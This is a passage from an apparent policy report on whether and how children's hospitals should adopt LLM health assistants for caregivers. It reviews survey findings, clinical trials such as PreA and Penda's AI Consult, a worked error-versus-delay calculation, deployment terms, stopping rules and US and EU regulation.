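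Fourteen of the 36 parents had used an AI tool, but for work, general questions or experiments rather than for health. Parents and young people doubted that ChatGPT was accurate enough for a rare and complicated disease. One parent worried that it might draw on unreliable or biased sources. Several young people and parents preferred sources they already knew, such as the National Health Service (NHS) website.

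Parents and young people were more open to a chatbot that health professionals had designed for the child's condition than to ChatGPT. On a five-point scale, parents' median likelihood of using it was 4, compared with 3 for ChatGPT, and young people's was 4, compared with 2. Parents' main reason for considering either was that they couldn't reach a specialist when they had a question, and one wrote that "any help is better than no help".

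The families had already shown interest in the project to build the specialist chatbot, which didn't exist yet, so their enthusiasm for it partly reflects trust in the people building it. That trust could be misplaced, since a children's hospital also helped build Xiaoyi, which still makes some serious errors.

Families in the workshop also wanted simple language just after the diagnosis and more technical explanations later, when simple ones begin to feel patronizing. Parents wanted the chatbot to sound like a mentor, while young people wanted it to sound more like a peer.

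Children seem to hold much the same view as the Boston physicians. In the focus groups described in *Children and adolescents' views on artificial intelligence in pediatric healthcare*, participants accepted AI as a supporting tool but wanted health professionals to review its output. Their main objections were loss of privacy and wrong diagnoses.

### What professional bodies recommend

In its *Policy Statement on the Role of AI* (2026), approved in June, the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry accepts AI in children's mental health care on certain conditions. It asks for testing in real settings that reflect the diversity of the American population, protection of minors' data, and disclosure to families when clinicians use AI. It also wants regulators to ensure that automated systems don't withhold needed care or override clinical judgment.

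These conditions address both hallucination and bias. But the statement sets no acceptable error rate and no limit on differences between groups, so a hospital could agree with every recommendation and still not know whether a particular assistant was good enough. The academy disclosed that AI had helped write the statement.

In a March 2026 review in *Pediatrics*, Grundmeier and colleagues advise parents and pediatricians about generative AI. According to a summary by the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, the review deals mostly with children's own use of the technology, including chatbots as companions, rather than with medical assistants. They warn that children aged 6 to 11 may struggle to recognize misinformation and that chatbots may respond badly to teenagers' questions about suicide.

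The review advises parents to look critically at anything AI generates and not to treat it as a replacement for clinical judgment. This advice is sound but hardest to follow for parents who can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, or who turned to a chatbot because they couldn't afford a doctor.

### Whether errors and bias prevent adoption

The strongest evidence that fear of errors keeps people from using chatbots is the low trust among those who don't use them. In KFF's first poll, only 18% of people who hadn't used AI for physical health advice trusted it to provide reliable health information, compared with 69% of those who had. Distrust may have kept people from trying it, or using it may have raised their trust. Both may be true, and one poll isn't enough to tell.

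For people who already use AI, the risk of errors seems to affect mainly what they use it for and who checks it. Physicians adopt it faster for summaries than for diagnosis, pediatricians object most to its use without oversight, and the British families wanted specialists involved. Privacy and liability influence the conditions clinicians set about as strongly as errors do. Many members of the public evidently upload their records despite worrying about privacy. The prospect of less paperwork, or of an answer when no doctor is available, often outweighs all these concerns.

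There is little sign that fear of demographic bias keeps people from using AI for health advice. KFF found no difference by race or ethnicity in its use for physical health advice, and Black and Hispanic adults were more likely than White adults to use it for mental health (21% and 19%, compared with 12%). Black and Hispanic adults may be concerned about unequal treatment but have fewer alternatives, or they may not know that a chatbot's advice can change with a patient's background. The Fujian questionnaire didn't list unequal treatment among the possible disadvantages, so it didn't measure how much caregivers care about it.

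Researchers have also given families little say in studies of these tools. Gasparini and colleagues point out that none of the 40 pediatric studies reviewed by Huang and colleagues involved parents, caregivers or patients in study design, model development or evaluation. At the British workshop, families asked for a record of their questions that their child's doctors could read, a request that researchers could not have predicted from error rates.

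## Deciding whether to adopt an assistant, and on what terms

A children's hospital that wants to offer caregivers an assistant at night, when its clinics are closed, should first describe the use narrowly enough that staff can tell when a conversation falls outside it. For example, the hospital could limit the assistant to "questions about fever and cough in children over three months old, in English or Spanish, from 6 p.m. to 8 a.m." It would then know which ages, languages and illnesses its test cases have to cover, whereas "questions about children's health" is too broad to test.

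The hospital then has to find out what these families do now. At routine appointments, staff could ask what the family did the last time the child fell ill at night. Asking only families who phoned a nurse or came to the emergency department would miss those who searched the web or waited, and those families may have the most to gain.

### What trials have found about benefit

Accuracy tests can't show whether an assistant leaves anyone better off. A few research teams have now run trials that randomly assign patients or clinicians to work with or without one.

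*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of PreA, a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and writes a report for the specialist. The trial included 2,069 patients and care partners and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China, where many patients see a specialist without first seeing a primary care doctor. One group used PreA alone, one used it with help from staff, and one didn't use it.

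Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who didn't use it, a reduction of 28.7%. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each PreA report, compared with 4 seconds for the control report, so their total time per patient fell by less, about 24%. Patients' total time went up because they spent 3.5 minutes chatting with PreA. They still rated communication with the doctor as easier than the control group did (3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44), although they knew which group they were in.

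Specialists rated the reports' value for coordinating care at 3.69 with PreA and 1.73 without it. This is the largest effect but the least informative, because the control report contained only the patient's age and sex, and almost any medical history would have scored better.

Tao and colleagues checked for errors by comparing PreA's reports with the specialists' notes. The two disagreed in 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, depending on whether the comparison covered history, diagnosis or tests. However, many notes were blank, and the specialists had read PreA's report before writing their notes. Consultations became shorter for men and women and at every level of income and education, but this isn't evidence that PreA made equally few mistakes for each group. The trial did not follow patients' health after the visit.

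The Kenyan evidence does include health outcomes. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Its tool, AI Consult, reads the record as the officer fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, was a partner in the study.

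In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later tested whether patients did better when clinicians used the tool. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned moves to emergency care and missed diagnoses. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

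After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio for failure was 0.77 in favor of the tool (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw rates slightly favored the control group, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic accounted for 23% of patients in the AI group but only 9% in the control group. The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

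Two differences between the studies may explain why the first study's results look better. The first study counted errors in care, and most primary care patients recover even if the clinician makes an error. Penda had also actively encouraged its staff to use the tool, whereas the trial let staff decide whether to use it.

Experts in the trial reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red signal and rated 42 (4.2%) as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. They also judged that the officers' decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 716 cases. Since over 90% of the advice was sound, officers seem to have lost more by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice. The tool's effect did not appear to vary with patients' age or sex, but there were only 196 treatment failures in total, so the trial could have missed a small or moderate difference.

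The study also can't establish that the tool is safe. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or were hospitalized, but Agweyu and colleagues warn against reading this as proof of equal safety. They estimate that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would require more than 100,000 patients.

### Trials in long-term illness and in children

*Design and Architecture of a Generative-AI-Supported, Nonphysician-Delivered Model for GDMT Optimization* (Navarese, Leader and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 60 patients with newly diagnosed heart failure at one English hospital. GDMT is the combination of drugs that guidelines recommend, which doctors usually increase step by step. Half the patients had a visit or call every two weeks with a staff member who had no medical training. The staff member entered symptoms, blood pressure and blood results into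 an assistant based on GPT-4 and heart-failure guidelines. A cardiologist reviewed each recommendation before the patient heard it.

After 12 weeks, these patients were closer to the recommended doses and had fewer hospital admissions than patients in usual care. The design paper reports the direction of these differences but not their size, and describes them as exploratory.

Patients in usual care had no fixed two-week schedule, so more frequent contact could explain much of the benefit. Navarese (2026), in *Reply*, answers that frequent visits were a deliberate part of the program and that the trial did not set out to isolate the AI's effect. That is fair, but a hospital still can't tell from the trial whether a nurse with a printed guideline and the same schedule would do as well.

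The cardiologist agreed with all of the assistant's recommendations early in the trial and with 93.4% at the end. Most disagreements arose because the assistant was too cautious, for example about borderline potassium. The trial excluded people with advanced kidney disease or cognitive impairment, for whom errors might be more common. It also had only 30 patients per arm, too few to compare demographic groups.

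A smaller trial suggests that chatbots may better meet patients' information needs when they use the patients' own data. In *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) assigned 45 dialysis patients in South Korea to a personalized chatbot that used documents along with their test results and drugs, a general chatbot that used only the documents, or standard care. After four weeks, the 14 patients who completed the trial with the personalized chatbot rated their remaining need for information at 2.93 out of 5, compared with 3.86 with the general chatbot. The personalized chatbot was not significantly better than standard care.

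Patients' reduced need for information is also an ambiguous benefit, because a confident wrong answer can satisfy them as well as a right one. Before the trial, experts rated the safety of the underlying model's answers at 3.67 out of 5. More broadly, the review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Chronic Disease Care* reports weaker effects on disease itself than on knowledge and self-management.

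No trial of comparable size seems to have tested an LLM assistant specifically in children's care. The Kenyan trial comes closest, since 3,553 of its 9,347 patients (38%) were under 18. Among children under five assessed for malnutrition, officers diagnosed it about as often with the tool (38%) as without it (36%). Tao and colleagues enrolled only adults, 131 of whom were attending a pediatric department.

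The trials designed for children are small or unfinished. Ouyang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Validating Large Language Models for Health Education*, ran a pilot trial of LLM-written materials about a hip disorder in children. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of Artificial Intelligence Health Education Accurately Linking System*, published a plan for a pilot trial in childhood asthma. Hunter and colleagues ran their test with 14 parents in intensive care partly to help design a randomized trial. A children's hospital adopting an assistant today therefore has to rely on evidence about adults or collect its own.

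### What to compare the assistant with

People who agree on an assistant's error rate can still disagree about whether to offer it, because some compare it with a good clinician and others with a web search at night or no care at all.

The best argument for the clinician standard is that an assistant changes what families do. A father who gets a clear answer under a hospital's name may not call anyone else. In KFF's poll, 42% of people who had asked a chatbot about physical health did not follow up with a provider. An assistant also gives the hospital a reason to cut its nurse line's hours, which would leave families with the poor alternative that was used to justify the assistant. A low standard would apply mostly to families with the least access to doctors, who would get a service that better-served families would not accept.

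On the other hand, comparing an assistant with a clinician doesn't help a sick child when no clinician is available. About 44% of conversations with Xiaoyi took place outside clinic hours. Wei and colleagues also found that fever accounted for 41% of conversations about symptoms overnight, compared with 33% during the day. If the hospital decides against offering an assistant, these parents will search the web or use a general chatbot that no pediatrician monitors. The resulting harm is easy to overlook, because nobody files an incident report when a family waits too long at home.

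However, an assistant doesn't always beat even the weaker alternative. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people to work through written medical scenarios using either an LLM or any other source they chose. Tested alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and were no better than the control group at this or at choosing where to seek care. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, and the participants weren't worried about a real child. But a hospital still has to test the assistant with caregivers, because a high score for the model alone is a poor guide to what a caregiver will do.

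If the assistant would add to existing care, the right comparison seems to be what families do at night without it, provided the hospital has checked what that is and commits to keeping its nurse line. If the assistant would take over work that a clinician does now, the clinician is the right comparison.

### Weighing errors against delayed care

Suppose caregivers have 10,000 night-time conversations with the hospital's assistant, and it makes severe errors as often as Xiaoyi did after its improvements, in 9 of 1,000 conversations. It would then make severe errors in about 90 conversations, but because that rate is based on only nine cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 170.

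Not every error leads to a harmful action, and some families seek care sooner because of the assistant. Only the error rate in the table comes from data. The other percentages are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Step | Value | Basis | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a severe error | 0.9% | Measured for Xiaoyi | 90 |
| Caregiver does not notice the error | 70% | Assumed | 63 |
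| Caregiver acts on it | 50% | Assumed | 32 harmful actions |
| Conversations about a child who needs urgent care | 2% | Assumed | 200 |
| Family would have waited too long without the assistant | 20% | Assumed | 40 |
| Assistant persuades the family to go | 50% | Assumed | 20 dangerous delays avoided |

If a harmful action and a dangerous delay are equally bad on average, the assistant does more harm than good here, by 32 to 20. The next table shows the effect of changing one value at a time.

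| Value changed | Harmful actions | Delays avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Severe errors in 0.4% of conversations | 14 | 20 |
| Severe errors in 1.7% of conversations | 60 | 20 |
| Caregivers miss 50% of errors | 23 | 20 |
| Caregivers miss 90% of errors | 41 | 20 |
| 5% of families would have waited too long | 32 | 5 |
| 60% of families would have waited too long | 32 | 60 |

The error rate and the share of families who would otherwise have waited too long can each reverse the decision. Changing how many errors caregivers miss doesn't reverse it within the range considered here. The share of families who would have waited too long has the widest plausible range, and might be 5% in a city with a good nurse line and 60% in a region without one. The break-even share is about 32%, but it could be anywhere from 14% to 60% given the uncertainty in the error rate.

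The dispute over the comparator is therefore largely about this number, which a hospital can estimate by asking families. That would probably take less work than narrowing the uncertainty range for the error rate, since halving its width would require about four times as many graded conversations.

The calculation leaves out less serious errors, needless trips to the hospital, and the reassurance that most families would get. It also treats all severe errors as equally harmful, although an unnecessary X-ray is much less harmful than advice to keep a baby with meningitis at home. A hospital should redo the calculation with its own clinicians' estimates of harm.

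It should also repeat the calculation for each group of families. Suppose 60% of the families who speak a particular language would wait too long without the assistant, but the assistant makes three times as many severe errors in that language. Per 10,000 conversations, it would prevent 60 dangerous delays but cause about 95 harmful actions. The families with the greatest need would be worse off, even if families benefited on average.

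Human review can also reverse the decision. If a nurse read each answer first and caught 80% of the severe errors, only about 6 harmful actions would remain. But that requires a nurse on duty all night, and families could then phone the nurse instead. The assistant would be worth having only if it let one nurse safely help many more families.

### Terms for four uses

The right terms depend on how quickly an error can hurt someone and who has a chance to stop it. The table gives terms that seem reasonable on current evidence.

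| Use | Who checks before anyone acts | What the assistant must not do | What to test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting for a clinician | The clinician who signs | Send a message itself or add findings nobody recorded | How many planted errors clinicians catch at their normal pace |
| General education | Nobody | Advise on one child's treatment | Whether it notices when a question becomes personal |
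| Dosing advice | Fixed software, plus a clinician for any change to a prescription | Supply a dose from the model's memory or answer without a current weight | Outdated weights, different syrup strengths, kidney disease |
| Urgent triage | Fixed emergency rules, plus a nurse before any advice to stay home | Lower the urgency that a rule has set | Many different emergencies, each run repeatedly and with varied patient descriptions |

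Drafting is the easiest use to approve, but only if clinicians read the drafts carefully. In the studies of drafted messages and summaries, clinicians often left errors in place. A hospital can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by putting known errors into practice drafts that will never reach a patient. If reviewers catch half of them, the hospital should plan for half of the errors in real drafts to get through. It should also treat a discharge instruction that contains a dose as dosing advice, even though a drafting tool wrote it.

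General education covers questions such as how an inhaler works or what to expect from an allergy test. The hospital can restrict the assistant to documents it has already checked and approved. But parents don't separate general from personal questions. A parent who asks how ibuprofen works may then ask whether to give more of it tonight, and the assistant has to switch to the stricter terms or hand the parent to a person.

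When a parent asks about a dose, the language model should only interpret the question and explain the result, while ordinary software looks up the dose, applies the child's weight and enforces the maximum. Similarly, rules prevented the heart-failure assistant from starting or increasing certain drugs when the heart rate, blood pressure or kidney function was too low, or when potassium was too high. The Korean kidney chatbot required a recent potassium result before answering whether a patient could eat bananas. A pediatric assistant could likewise refuse to give a dose without the child's current weight.

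Triage needs the strictest terms because an error can do harm within hours. ChatGPT Health missed about half the emergencies in one test, and most of the misses came from a single asthma case, so a model that does well on average can still be unsafe for a child with a particular illness. Rules should run before the model and send the most recognizable emergencies, such as a child with blue lips or a young baby with a fever, straight to urgent care. The model may then raise the urgency but never lower it. Advice to stay home is the riskiest answer, so a nurse should confirm it where one is available. Where no nurse is available, a health service could reasonably accept weaker terms if its own figures resemble the favorable case in the calculation.

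### Starting small

An assistant can begin by answering real questions, with only the clinicians who grade the answers seeing them. This tests it on misspellings, missing details and messages from worried parents at no risk to patients. This stage can't show how caregivers would react to the answers, so the next one needs real users and close supervision.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) shows one way to test an assistant under supervision. Patients chatted with Google's AMIE system before an urgent-care visit while a supervisor monitored the conversation. Their clinician then received a summary and the full transcript. Every patient saw a clinician afterward, so the clinician could catch AMIE's mistakes before they affected care. A children's hospital could do the same with families who already have an appointment, and open a night service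 only after it has graded enough of those conversations.

Success at one stage justifies moving only to the next stage. A few dozen conversations can reveal confusing questions and technical faults, but they are too few to measure how often severe errors occur.

### Monitoring and stopping

The hospital should write its stopping rules before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to excuse bad results. Suppose it is willing to accept severe errors in 1% of conversations, and its clinicians grade 300 randomly chosen conversations each month. At that rate, they would find about three severe errors a month on average. The hospital could decide to pause the service if they find eight or more.

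If the true rate stays at 1%, this rule has about a 1% chance of a false alarm in any month, or roughly 13% over a year. If the rate rises to 3%, the rule has about a 68% chance of catching the rise in the first month and a 90% chance within two. A lower threshold would catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms. For a service as busy as Xiaoyi, 300 conversations are about a sixth of the monthly total.

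For some events, a single occurrence should be enough to stop the service. These include a serious injury that the advice plausibly caused, an answer containing another patient's data, and a failure on any emergency that the assistant had previously handled correctly. One named person should have authority to switch the assistant off at any hour without asking the vendor. Families who open it during a pause should see a telephone number that someone answers.

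Monthly samples are far too small to compare severe errors between patient groups, so the hospital has to pool results over many months. In the meantime, it can repeat its counterfactual audit and its tests in each language at regular intervals. If either reveals a clear and unjustified difference, the hospital should suspend the affected use until the vendor fixes the problem. Withdrawing the service only from the group it serves badly would protect those families from errors but widen the gap in access, so they would need another service.

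Hospitals should treat a new version of the model as a new product. Tao and colleagues froze their chatbot before enrolling patients, so their results apply to one fixed version. Commercial models change more often, and a newer one can be worse at a particular task, as GPT-5 was at rejecting invented details. The contract should require the vendor to announce changes in advance and let the hospital keep the old version until it has rerun its tests.

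The hospital should also stop using the assistant if the expected benefit doesn't appear. An assistant that makes few errors may still waste money and attention if families don't seek care any sooner or nurses spend as long as before on each question. Setting a date for that decision, perhaps a year after launch, makes it harder for the hospital to keep the service out of habit.

### What the law requires

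In the United States, a 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies to hospitals and clinics that receive federal health funding. It forbids them to discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through tools that support decisions about patient care. Since May 2025, it has also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

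The rule doesn't require a particular test or set a maximum difference between groups. Its list doesn't include income or housing, although in several audits these affected models' output more than race did. A hospital could therefore comply with the rule and still miss some of the largest differences researchers have found.

Federal law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration. To qualify, the software must be meant for health professionals and let them review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on it. An assistant that gives caregivers individual advice on diagnosis or treatment doesn't qualify. Makers of regulated devices need evidence of safety and effectiveness in proportion to the risk, but the law sets no maximum rate of hallucination.

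In the European Union, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually counts as a medical device that an outside body must assess. The EU's AI Act classes such software as high-risk, along with systems that triage emergency patients. The Act requires makers of these systems to check their data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to illegal discrimination, state how accurate the system is, and design it so that people can oversee it. Hospitals must follow the maker's instructions and monitor how the system performs.

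These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. Rules in both places may change again, so an adopter should confirm the current text and dates before signing a contract.
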